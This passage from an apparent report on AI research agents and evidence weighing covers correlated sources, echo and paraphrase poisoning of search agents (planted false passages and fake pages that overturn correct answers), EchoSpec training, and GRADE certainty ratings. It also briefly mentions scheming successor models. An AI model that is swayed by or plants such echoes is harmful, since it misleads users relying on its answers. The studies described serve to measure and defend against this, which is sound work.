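The effective number of reports, m, falls from n to 1 as the correlation c rises from 0 to 1. Eight reports correlated at 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones (8/4.5). More reports of the same kind would hardly help, because m cannot exceed 1/c, which is 2 here. If the errors follow a normal distribution and all eight estimates are the same, the agent can raise a single report's ratio to the power m. That gives 4 to the power 1.8, or about 12, and a probability of 57%.

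The formula assumes that every report is equally precise and every pair equally correlated, which is seldom true of web pages. It also requires the correlation between the sources' errors. An agent that infers this from how often its sources agree will overestimate it, since good sources agree whenever they are right. The formula applies to averages of measurements and can mislead badly when used on yes-or-no reports.

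### Shared trials, methods and models

Two reviews of the same trials depend on the same evidence, even if different teams wrote them independently. A second review still helps, because it protects the agent against a mistake in the first. Suppose, as in the earlier chain, that the trials are sound with probability 0.8, a review reports them correctly with probability 0.75, and a failure at either step produces a random answer. One review raises the agent's probability to 31%. A second raises the combined ratio to 7.6 and the probability to 46%, compared with 64% if it had covered new trials. No number of further reviews can raise the ratio above 9, the ratio for the trials if read without error, or the probability above 50%. The agent should count the trials and treat the reviews as checks on its reading of them.

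Two laboratories with separate roots can still be wrong together if they share a flawed method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard test registers success whatever the compound does. If the test is sound, a laboratory always reports success when the compound works, and does so by mistake one time in six when it does not. The probability of a false success from one laboratory is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25, so its ratio is again 4. For two laboratories, the probability that both report a false success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/36 = 0.125, so their combined ratio is 8 instead of 16. For eight laboratories the ratio is almost exactly 10, because eight false successes would almost certainly be due to a flawed test. This brings the agent's confidence that the compound works to 53%, and more laboratories using the same test cannot raise it further. A single success from a laboratory using an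 unrelated method with a ratio of 4 would raise it to 82%.

The effective-number formula fails in this example. If the compound does not work, the correlation between any two laboratories' reports is one third. For two laboratories, the formula gives 1.5 effective reports and a ratio of 8, which is correct. For eight, it gives 2.4 effective reports and a ratio of 28, nearly three times the true figure, because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often all eight are wrong at once.

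Pages written by language models are even harder to trace, because a model can reword a claim without citing anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why errors in machine-written research tend to occur together. The models may share weights, training data and the biases of whatever system rewarded them, and the research may share assumptions and methods. In the paper's example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). A reader who treated them as ten independent findings would be too confident, even if each paper were sound. Kawada and Kellis also warn that three agents sharing a model family or a document collection may provide much less independent information than a reader would expect from three separate messages.

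If one model wrote several of the foundation's eight pages, their common source might be a document in its training data, or they might have no source at all. The danger is greater if the agent reading them is a related model, because the pages may repeat what it already believed, leading it to count its own prior as new evidence. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted a source's errors more often when they already found the wrong answers plausible.

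### Correct answers with one root

An agent can get the right answer and still misrepresent how much evidence it has. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, from October 2026, tests for this with a six-layer procedure called CSEG. A judge reads the question, the retrieved pages, the answer and its citations, and checks in order whether:

1. a central claim cites a real and relevant page;
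2. at least two cited pages support that claim;
3. those pages trace back to at least two independent roots;
4. the answer recognises any conflict between the sources;
5. it states a consensus without exaggerating it, or attributes each side of a conflict to the right sources;
6. it resolves a conflict by weighing authority, date and internal consistency.

The judge stops at the first failure and gives the number of that layer as the score. An answer that passes every applicable layer gets a 7.

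The researchers audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which the service's own checker had marked correct. In 85 of them, or 33.2%, the cited pages did not have independent origins. Another 27 had failed earlier in the audit because they lacked a valid citation or a second source, and 32 missed a conflict. Another 85 passed every layer of the audit.

A failure at layer 3 doesn't always make an answer worse. For example, one official record is enough to establish the year a treaty was signed. But when an answer displays three links that trace back to one root, a user or another agent may mistake them for three confirmations. The audit covers only one service, so the one-third figure may not hold elsewhere.

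The researchers used the CSEG score to reward an 8-billion-parameter model for the answers it wrote from a fixed set of retrieved pages. On 512 questions, this training raised the share of answers that got past the independence layer from 31% to 62%. Better wording cannot add a second independent source, so if all the support in the retrieved pages comes from one study, no honest answer can pass that layer, and the agent would have to search again.

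### Paraphrases and borrowed names

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared repeated evidence with varied evidence. The dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. Naphade recorded each model's answer without any documents, then supplied up to ten passages that opposed it. The passages either came from different documents or were rewordings of a single document.

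On a sample of 200 questions, all four models changed their answers more often for the rewordings than for different documents. Llama-3.1-70B did so 70% of the time for rewordings and 63% for different documents, and a Gemini 2.5 model did so 76% and 64% of the time. With only one or two passages, different documents had more effect on Llama-3.1-70B, but with more passages the rewordings did. When the models started with one passage on each side, they changed their answers less often and repetition had less effect, though smaller models still sometimes favoured it.

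The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the models, because ten rewordings of one clear passage may be easier to follow than ten web documents of uneven quality. Naphade also did not establish that the different documents came from different original sources. Even so, a model that weighed corroboration properly should not have been swayed more by the rewordings than by the different documents.

Kawada and Kellis found that language models strongly discount exact repetitions, but models may not discount a copy that carries a new outlet's name or has been lightly reworded. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether language models would accept claims in news reports. Llama 3.2 never accepted a claim from a single report or from three copies in one outlet, but it accepted 71% when the same three copies carried the names of three outlets. Gemini Pro accepted 64% of claims with a single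 report, 76% with identical copies from three outlets, and 100% when the wording also differed.

When a note told Gemini Pro that all the copies had one source, the model made a different error and rejected every claim, including true ones. Under Bayes' rule, the note should have returned it to the 64% it gave a single report, because learning that a page is a copy is no evidence against the original.

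The same weakness appears in complete research agents. *ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) reports that *Evidence Laundering*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, found that deep research agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. A filter that merged pages with the same underlying structure reduced the effect. Yang and colleagues tried this kind of filter on echoes without a common template, and it made no difference.

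Stronger models may resist misinformation better. Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search* describes a developer's August 2026 test in which nine open-weight models easily rejected isolated falsehoods. GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8 were never fooled by fake pages. But surrounding a real source with several fake pages that made the same false claim lowered average accuracy by 22 points.

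### How echoes cut a search short

These studies mostly concern what a model does with documents already in front of it. In a November 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues examined how echoes affect the search itself. Their agents answered 1,114 questions that need more than one step, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The agents could search 21 million short Wikipedia passages up to four times per question, and saw three passages each time. For each question, the researchers left in place a primary passage that they knew stated the answer, and added one, three or eight paraphrases of a bare claim giving a wrong answer.

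The main measure, deference, is the share of originally correct answers that switched to the planted one. In the first set of tests, on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and the trained agent Search-R1, a single echo overturned 29 to 48% of correct answers. Eight echoes overturned 58 to 73% across all the models, which included five base models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven agents trained by reinforcement learning. Size did not help, as the 32-billion-parameter model deferred 63% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 61%. All of these are small open models, and those in the first set answered only 17 to 26% of the questions correctly even without echoes.

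Repetition was just as effective when the repeated answer was correct. Repeating the correct answer eight times raised accuracy to between 48 and 57%, while repeating the false one eight times lowered it to between 5 and 9%. In both cases the agents stopped searching earlier, with Search-R1 going from about 2.5 searches per question to 1.9.

Most of the overturned answers came from runs that never reached the primary passage. The researchers tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on questions it had originally answered correctly. The versions found the primary passage in 53 to 72% of runs with one echo, but in only 20 to 31% with eight. With eight echoes, they adopted the false answer 25 to 34% of the time when they found the passage, about as often as with a single echo, and 70 to 85% of the time when they did not. For the untrained version, these figures imply that about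 nine in ten of the overturned answers came from runs that missed the primary passage.

Part of this gap may exist because the questions on which an agent finds the primary passage are also easier. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives better evidence of cause. In each of its 100 tasks, no single true document states the answer, so the agent must combine several records, while one false summary states a wrong answer outright. GPT-5.4 got 12 tasks right when it had to search for the records, and 91 when the researchers gave it every record along with the same false summary. When searching, it found at least one useful record in every task but a complete set in only 16. The false summary was also associated with shorter searches, down from 7.1 to 4.5 on average.

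### Training an agent to look past echoes

Yang and colleagues blame the usual training reward, which is 1 for an answer that exactly matches the correct one and 0 for anything else. An agent trained this way gains nothing by searching past the first page that states an answer. It also gains nothing by abstaining, since abstaining and guessing wrong both score 0. Before such training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, this rate fell to between 3 and 14%, depending on the run.

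Their alternative, EchoSpec, has two stages. In the first, a larger model receives a hint naming the articles that lead to the answer. The researchers keep the runs in which it searched properly and reached the right result, remove the hint, and train the smaller model to imitate those runs. In the second stage, the smaller model practises on altered document collections. Some contain extra copies of the primary passage, or echoes of a true or false claim. In others, the researchers rewrote the primary passage to give a new answer, or deleted it so that abstaining is correct. True and false echoes differ only in the answer, so the model can't learn to recognise false ones by their style.

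The reward in the second stage depends on both the answer and the evidence behind it.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary passage found | 1 |
| Right answer, primary passage not found | 0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstains when the evidence exists | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

If an agent has found the primary passage and is right with probability p, answering earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when p is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Without the primary passage, the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. For a general penalty λ, the threshold with the primary passage is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 0.1 suits a quiz, but an agent about to spend a foundation's money would need a much larger one.

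The agent gets a further bonus for finding the primary passage and the articles that lead to it. The bonus depends only on what the agent retrieved, so it encourages searching without changing the choice between answering and abstaining. Yang and colleagues also had to change the training method, because a standard version divides rewards by their spread within a group of attempts. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 trains the model the same way as a penalty of 10.

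With eight echoes, the training lowered deference from 59% to 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 63% to 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 31% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both stages were necessary. In Qwen2.5-7B, deference was 47% after the first stage alone and 69% after a version of the second alone. Forcing Search-R1 to search at least three times was much less effective, leaving deference at 56%, presumably because extra searches help little if they are poorly targeted.

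The retrained Qwen2.5-7B was still far from reliable. With eight echoes present, it found the primary passage for 26% of all questions, up from 7%, and answered 17% correctly, up from 6%. Deference was 19% when the echoes came from the model that wrote the training echoes, but 39% when they came from an unfamiliar model. The retrained model abstained on 38% of questions when the evidence was deleted, less than before any training, and on 28% when it was intact. So the training prevented the collapse in abstention, but the model still did not detect missing evidence very well.

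Filtering works better when combined with training. TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages, reduced the untrained model's deference to 23%, but accuracy reached only 9% because removing those passages does not retrieve the primary one. With both the filter and the new training, deference fell to 13% and accuracy rose to 19%.

### When more copies make little difference

The results of *Is Deep Research Reliable?* seem to conflict with this. With one planted document, 54.7% of the open-source agents' reports were misled, compared with 59.5% with two, 61% with three, and 58.3% with five. None of the six combinations of framework and model showed a steady rise. The rate for Gemini Deep Research did rise, from 27% with one document to 54% with three, but then it levelled off too.

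The two studies differ in the strength of the first document. Yang and colleagues' echoes are unsupported claims, whereas the planted documents in these tests looked like scientific papers from respected institutions. One document that persuasive may be enough to mislead the agent on most tasks where it can be misled. *DRNOISE* fits this explanation, since a single false summary overturned 73 to 98% of correct answers in its four stronger models. The curves are also more alike than the headline figures suggest. In the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, deference rose from 42% to 57% between one echo and three, but only to 59% with eight.

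The number of search results probably matters as well. With three passages per search, eight echoes can fill the first page of results and hide the primary passage. The agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* saw ten results per search, so five planted documents could never occupy more than half. Many of their tasks also had no single passage for the false documents to displace. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist, and there are few web pages refuting such things. Varying the number of results while keeping the documents the same could separate these explanations, but none of these studies did this.

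The planted documents carried the names of different institutions, so they looked like separate confirmations, and an agent that weighed corroboration properly would have found five more convincing than one. The flat result therefore does not show that agents had learned to discount copies. An agent that treats five apparent confirmations like one may also give no extra weight to the results when eight laboratories really have tested the compound.

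## Grading a whole body of evidence with GRADE

Suppose the foundation's agent traces its eight pages to their original sources and finds eight separate experiments. It still has to decide how much those experiments establish together, given their flaws. Doctors and the panels that write their guidelines have faced this problem for decades, and their standard tool is now GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An informal group of researchers began work on it in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries have endorsed or use it.

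Reviewers who use GRADE give each body of evidence one of four certainty ratings: high, moderate, low or very low. A body of evidence means all the studies that bear on one question, not a single study, journal or web page. Before rating the evidence, reviewers count multiple reports of the same study as one study. The GRADE guidance had spread across many articles, so in 2025 Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and colleagues set out the essentials in a seven-part series in *The BMJ* called Core GRADE.

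### The question and its outcomes

Reviewers first frame the question in four parts, which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) calls PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For the foundation, the question might be whether people with the disease (population) who take the compound (intervention) live longer (outcome) than people on the usual treatment (comparison). If an agent searches for "does the compound work", it leaves all four parts unspecified, and a page about mice looks like an answer. If the question specifies people, the agent can easily see that the page doesn't match.

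Reviewers then rate each outcome separately, because the same trials can be strong evidence on one and weak on another. A trial with 400 patients may measure pain well but record too few deaths to show whether the treatment affects survival. Bias can also differ between outcomes, since an assessor who knows which patients received the drug may score their pain too generously but is unlikely to misjudge whether they are alive. If a panel needs one rating for the whole body of evidence, it usually takes the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* For example, if pain relief and serious bleeding are both critical, and certainty is high for the first but low for the second, the overall rating would usually be low.

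### What reviewers are certain of

In GRADE, "certainty" means how sure reviewers can be that the real effect falls above or below a chosen threshold, or inside a chosen range. The working group has used the term this way since 2017, as Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues recount in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*. "High certainty" does not mean that the studies were good or that the effect is large, though people often read it that way. A rating is incomplete until the reviewer has named the threshold or range.

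*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds: the null, meaning no effect, and the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change that patients would consider important. The reviewer chooses a threshold, pools the studies into a single estimate, and rates the certainty that the true effect is on the same side of the threshold as the estimate. If the estimate is smaller than the MID, the reviewer rates the certainty that the treatment has little or no effect, and that certainty can be high.

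Reviewers judge the importance of an effect by its absolute size. A drug that halves the risk of death prevents one death per 100 patients if the risk was 2%, and 20 if it was 40%.

The choice of threshold can change the rating even when the data stay the same. A review of trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so reviewers who ask only whether steroids reduce deaths do not lower the rating for imprecision. Reviewers who set the MID at 5 deaths per 1,000 do not lower it either. But those who set it at 10 lower the rating by one level, because the interval includes effects too small to matter. None of these reviewers is wrong, because each is rating the certainty of an answer to a different question.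 An agent that copies "moderate certainty" from a review without the threshold therefore leaves out part of the finding.

### Starting levels and reasons to change them

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low certainty because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons.

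Reviewers first look at risk of bias, or flaws in how researchers carried out the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they received or dropping out. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has reviewers class each study as low or high risk and then check how much weight each class carries in the pooled estimate. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55 to 65% of the weight, reviewers usually lower the rating. If low-risk studies carry a substantial share, reviewers compare the results of the two classes. In another review of steroids for pneumonia, three low-risk trials with 1,288 patients found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while six high-risk trials with 359 patients found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. When the two classes agree, reviewers keep all the studies, because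 the flaws apparently had little effect on the results.

The direction of a bias matters too. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew who was taking the extra drug and would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects. The likely bias therefore strengthened the conclusion that the drug was safe, so the reviewers did not rate down the evidence.

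Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. Reviewers often measure it with I², an estimate of the share of variation between results that is not due to chance. I² can be misleadingly high when the studies are very large, because even trivial differences between their results are then larger than chance would explain. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) recommends looking at a plot of the individual results instead. Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies, such as when the question is about people but the studies used mice.

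Imprecision depends mainly on whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold. Reviewers also check surprisingly large effects, since later trials often fail to repeat them. If a treatment appears to cut risk by more than 30 or 40%, they compare the total number of patients with the optimal information size, the number that a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. With a 20% risk in the control group, the usual formula gives about 900 patients per group to detect a 25% reduction in risk and about 610 to detect a 30% reduction. The choice between these figures can change whether the sample counts as large enough, as in an antimalarial example in *Misusing I2*, where the trials had enough patients by the 30% standard but not by the 25% one.

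Publication bias arises when studies go unpublished because of their results. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. In the journals, therefore, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared to be positive, while the agency had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. An agent that searches the web has the same problem, and reading the pages it finds more carefully will not reveal the missing ones. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to suspect publication bias when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

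Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised studies if they have not lowered it. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can add one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can add two, because a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to produce so large an effect. For example, studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating from low to moderate.

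A dose-response gradient, in which larger doses bring larger effects, can also raise certainty, but it can be misleading. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, and the heaviest smokers also drank the most coffee.

### One rating from start to finish

Guyatt and colleagues take another example from a review of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The review compared a reduced steroid dose (the intervention) with the standard dose (the comparison) in patients with the disease (the population), and one of its outcomes was death.

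The reduced dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the reviewers set the MID at 10 per 1,000, the estimate exceeds it, so they rate their certainty that the reduction in deaths is important. The rating starts at high. It drops one level because the interval includes reductions smaller than 10. It drops another because the interval also includes increases well above 10, which makes the data compatible with both important harm and important benefit. Guyatt and colleagues assume no concerns about the other four reasons for rating down, so the final rating is low.

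The last step is to put the rating into words. GRADE provides standard phrases, so that readers can recognise the level from the sentence.

| Certainty | Standard wording, with the MID as threshold |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

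Reviewers therefore conclude that the reduced dose may result in an important reduction in deaths. Reviewers who cannot decide whether to rate the evidence down by one level or two ask whether "likely" or "may" better describes what they know. An agent that summarises such a review should keep the word "may", because dropping it presents low-certainty evidence as high-certainty.

### Disagreement between raters

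Each step leaves room for competent people to disagree. Even the rule for calling a single study high-risk varies. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review team that required only one serious flaw, another that required two out of seven possible flaws, and a third that required three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and any higher number questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever establish the right threshold.

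Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared two groups of human raters who had applied RoB 2, the leading checklist for trials, to the same studies. Their median kappa was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much better on how well researchers had randomised the patients (0.63) than on most other items.

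GRADE's defenders do not deny the disagreement, but they argue that when reviewers write down each judgement, readers can see where they differ and redo any step they reject, which an expert's overall impression does not allow. The GRADE Working Group (2026) also advises teams to fix their decision rules before they start. Having written judgements is a good reason to prefer GRADE to unaided opinion, but it does not make the label itself more reliable, and an agent that reads only the label does not benefit from the written reasons.

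A reader's letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry, that people use a formal rating to make flawed studies seem more credible. The five reasons for rating down should prevent this, but only if raters apply them strictly.

### Study design and mechanism

Philosophers of science have raised a deeper objection to letting study design set the starting level. John Worrall pointed out in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002) that randomisation does not guarantee equal groups. In any one trial, chance can leave the groups unequal in any of indefinitely many factors that affect the outcome. Statisticians answer that the confidence interval already allows for chance imbalances. This is fair, but it does not show that a careful comparison without randomisation must be much worse.

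Worrall's main example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Around 1980, roughly four in five newborns with a severe form of lung failure died on conventional treatment, while roughly four in five survived on ECMO. Doctors still ran randomised trials, and babies in the conventional groups died. Core GRADE gives no clear answer in such a case. It treats comparisons with past patients as almost always at high risk of bias, which would put the evidence for ECMO at very low certainty and rule out raising that rating. But Guyatt and colleagues also accept that insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis and adrenaline for anaphylactic shock need no formal study, because untreated patients nearly always did badly. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether a death rate of four in five is close enough to "nearly always" for the same reasoning to apply.

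Nancy Cartwright argued in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that a well-run trial proves its conclusion only for the people in it. Other methods can prove their conclusions equally well if their assumptions hold, so Cartwright would scrutinize a method's assumptions rather than go by its name. Jacob Stegenga went further in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), arguing for abandoning rankings of methods because the quality of evidence depends on many features that no single ordering captures.

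These arguments succeed against a rigid hierarchy of study designs. GRADE is less vulnerable to them because study design sets only the starting level of certainty. Evidence from randomised trials can fall to very low certainty, and evidence from non-randomised studies can rise. Some questions don't need randomisation. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days. Hardly anyone suffers that without the procedure, so Guyatt and colleagues count the study as high-certainty evidence even though it had no comparison group. But starting randomised trials two levels higher is still a convention, because the arguments for randomisation don't show that the gap should be two levels rather than one.

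Knowledge of how a treatment works is not one of GRADE's reasons for raising a rating. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires both a statistical association and evidence of a mechanism. An association alone may be due to something else, as with coffee and cancer, and a known mechanism makes that less likely.

Past advice on infant sleep shows the risk of giving mechanisms too much weight. For years, Benjamin Spock's best-selling childcare manual advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, on the plausible reasoning that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. The studies behind the odds ratio of 4.46 later showed how dangerous that advice was. GRADE's caution about mechanisms therefore has a basis, but giving them no weight is hard to defend. A well-tested mechanism is also evidence and has its own likelihood ratio.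 For a compound that has never been tested in people, it may be most of the available evidence.

### Why a label is not a probability

An agent needs a probability to weigh a possible loss against a possible gain, but GRADE provides an ordered label: high, moderate, low or very low. The steroid examples show why no fixed set of four probabilities can replace these labels. If the studies are unbiased, their errors follow a normal distribution, and all effect sizes were equally plausible beforehand, the agent can use the estimate and its interval to calculate the probability that the true effect lies beyond the threshold.

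| Result (deaths per 1,000) | Threshold | Levels lost for imprecision | Probability that the true reduction exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: 29 fewer (52 to 6 fewer) | 0 | None | 99% |
| Pneumonia: 29 fewer (52 to 6 fewer) | 5 | None | 98% |
| Pneumonia: 29 fewer (52 to 6 fewer) | 10 | One | 95% |
| Vasculitis: 21 fewer (60 fewer to 36 more) | 10 | Two | 67% |
| Invented: 12 fewer (21 to 3 fewer) | 10 | One | 67% |

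The pneumonia rating drops a level between 98% and 95%, a difference that would seldom change a decision. The last two rows have the same probability but would normally receive different labels. The invented result loses only one level because its interval contains no harm, whereas the vasculitis interval includes a serious increase in deaths. So the label combines how probable the benefit is with how bad the alternative might be. That makes sense as advice to a doctor, but an agent that turned the label into a probability and then added the harm of failure would count some of that harm twice.

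GRADE also makes almost no use of prior probabilities. The check on implausibly large effects is an exception, because it is based on the expectation that most treatments have only small effects. Otherwise, two treatments with identical trial results get identical ratings, even if one was a promising drug and the other a homeopathic remedy.

Guyatt and colleagues never meant the labels to be probabilities, and reviewers are supposed to publish the estimate and the interval beside them. *Core GRADE unpacked* (Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers view both the individual reasons and the overall certainty as continua, so a rating can lie near the top or bottom of its level.

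An agent can go further by treating the reasons for rating down as chances that the studies are misleading. For the pneumonia result with a threshold of 10, suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the trials are too biased to be informative. It puts the probability of an important benefit at 95% if the trials are informative and 10% if they aren't, so its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%. The 20% is a guess, but stating it lets others challenge it, and the agent can use the 78% directly in its decision. Finding out whether highly rated bodies of evidence hold up better than low-rated ones requires checking their track records.

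### Questions outside medicine

The GRADE Working Group hopes to support decisions in all sectors, and several parts of its method apply outside medicine. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to replace a component in a company's software. It can frame the question in four parts: the system, the new component, the current one, and the outcomes of speed and security. It can rate its evidence on speed separately from its evidence on security, which will often be much thinner. It can decide before searching that a gain of less than 50 milliseconds doesn't matter. It can go through the reasons for doubt one at a time, including the possibility that people whose upgrade failed never wrote about it.

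Other parts of GRADE need several comparable studies of the same effect, because a single study gives no pooled estimate and no inconsistency to assess. Statistical tests for missing studies need at least ten available studies. The thresholds of 2 and 5 for large effects come from models of hidden differences between groups of patients, and there is no reason to expect them to suit software. The starting levels also assume that a randomised trial was possible. For a single fact, such as the year of a treaty or whether a seal fits a washing machine, there is no effect to estimate, so the agent has to judge its sources by their reliability and independence.

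The working group discourages "modified GRADE" systems because one of its aims was to end the confusion caused by competing scales. An agent that borrows the checklist should therefore not describe its result as a GRADE rating.

### Can AI systems do the grading?

A full GRADE rating takes trained people a long time, and most questions don't have one. Researchers have been testing whether language models could help. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (April 2024), Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues had five models apply checklists on how well reviews were reported (PRISMA), how rigorous their methods were (AMSTAR), and how closely trials resembled everyday practice (PRECIS-2). These checklists differ from GRADE but involve similar work.

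Individual people matched the agreed human answer 89% of the time on the first two checklists and about 75% of the time on the third. The best models matched it 70%, 74% and 55% of the time on the same three checklists. When one person was paired with one model and a second person reviewed their disagreements, accuracy on AMSTAR was 91 to 95%, and less than a third of the items went to the second person. On PRECIS-2, more than 70% of the items did, so the pairing saved little work.

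Later tests show a similar split between finding information and judging it. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* tested models on yes-or-no questions about the methods of systematic reviews, and one model exceeded 80% accuracy and a kappa of 0.60 on every item. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* compared scores from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human scores for 1,423 articles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the results ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on what was being scored. Agreement was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and whether a study's measures were valid.

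Poor agreement between people limits what a test of risk-of-bias judgments can show. In the RoB 2 comparison described above, OpenAI's o3 model had a median kappa of 0.33 with one of the two human groups and 0.14 with the other, compared with 0.28 between the groups. The experts did not provide a stable standard to measure the model against, so the 0.33 does not show that it is as good as an expert.

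*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) comes closest to a test of the whole procedure. Its semi-automated tool, URSE, applied an adapted version of GRADE to 115 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials. It gave the same level as the human raters 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement. URSE was 97% accurate on the number of participants, 98% on the quality of the review's methods and 90% on inconsistency, but only 73% on risk of bias. If the errors were independent and any one error made the final level wrong, these accuracies would give 62% agreement overall, close to the actual 63.2%. Judging risk of bias better would therefore probably help most.

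Once people have made the difficult judgements, simple rules can handle most of the remaining grading. In *Paper 1* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers rated the bias and indirectness of each study, and fixed rules then derived the certainty of the evidence for 374 treatment comparisons. The rules matched the reviewers' final consensus on every comparison with a single study and on 96% of those with more. These figures probably overstate the rules' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the suggested rating before confirming or changing it. Most comparisons were also easy cases, since 292 of the 374 had only one study.

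Asking a model directly how strong the evidence for a claim is would take less work. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested this in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, using 22 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters and 20,611 clinical claims that already had grades. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical estimator that read the models' internal activity scored a median of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. As with the source records discussed earlier, the models carried some information that they did not use in their answers, although the wording of the claims also revealed some of it. Larger models did not carry more of this information, and reasoning models carried the least.

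None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Developers will still need to compare the models' judgements with those of several trained raters, because one rater is too noisy a standard.

### GRADE as a ranking of sources

Some AI systems borrow GRADE's name but use only a ranking of document types. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of medical AI with 92 questions on lung cancer. An agent wrote the marking scheme by searching clinical guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials, and finally observational studies, and it noted the certainty of what it found. GRADE contains no such search order, and a guideline can rest on very weak evidence. *GAPS* reports 90% agreement with clinicians and a kappa of 0.77, but these figures are for the quality of the automatically written questions, so they do not show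 that the agent can grade evidence.

On the test, GPT-5 scored 0.68 out of 1 on decisions that guidelines fully covered. Where the evidence was sparse or conflicting, it scored 0.45 and the other four models scored below 0.35. Agents will most need a sound grade of the evidence in these cases.

ET-RAG, described in *A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Biomedical Literature Analysis*, uses the ranking earlier, when it chooses which passages a model will read. Similarity to the question makes up 50% of each passage's score, type of evidence 30% and recency 20%. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a passage with the top evidence score can outrank an equally recent one with the bottom score even when its similarity is nearly 0.6 lower. This could rank a meta-analysis above a case report, but it could also rank a large review of a slightly different question above a small trial on exactly the right one.

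On 40 questions drawn from ten papers about Alzheimer's disease, ET-RAG scored 0.86, compared with 0.70 for a system that ranked by similarity alone. The test was small and added evidence type and recency together, so their separate effects are unknown. It also did not check the grades against human ratings.

### Official and commercial graders

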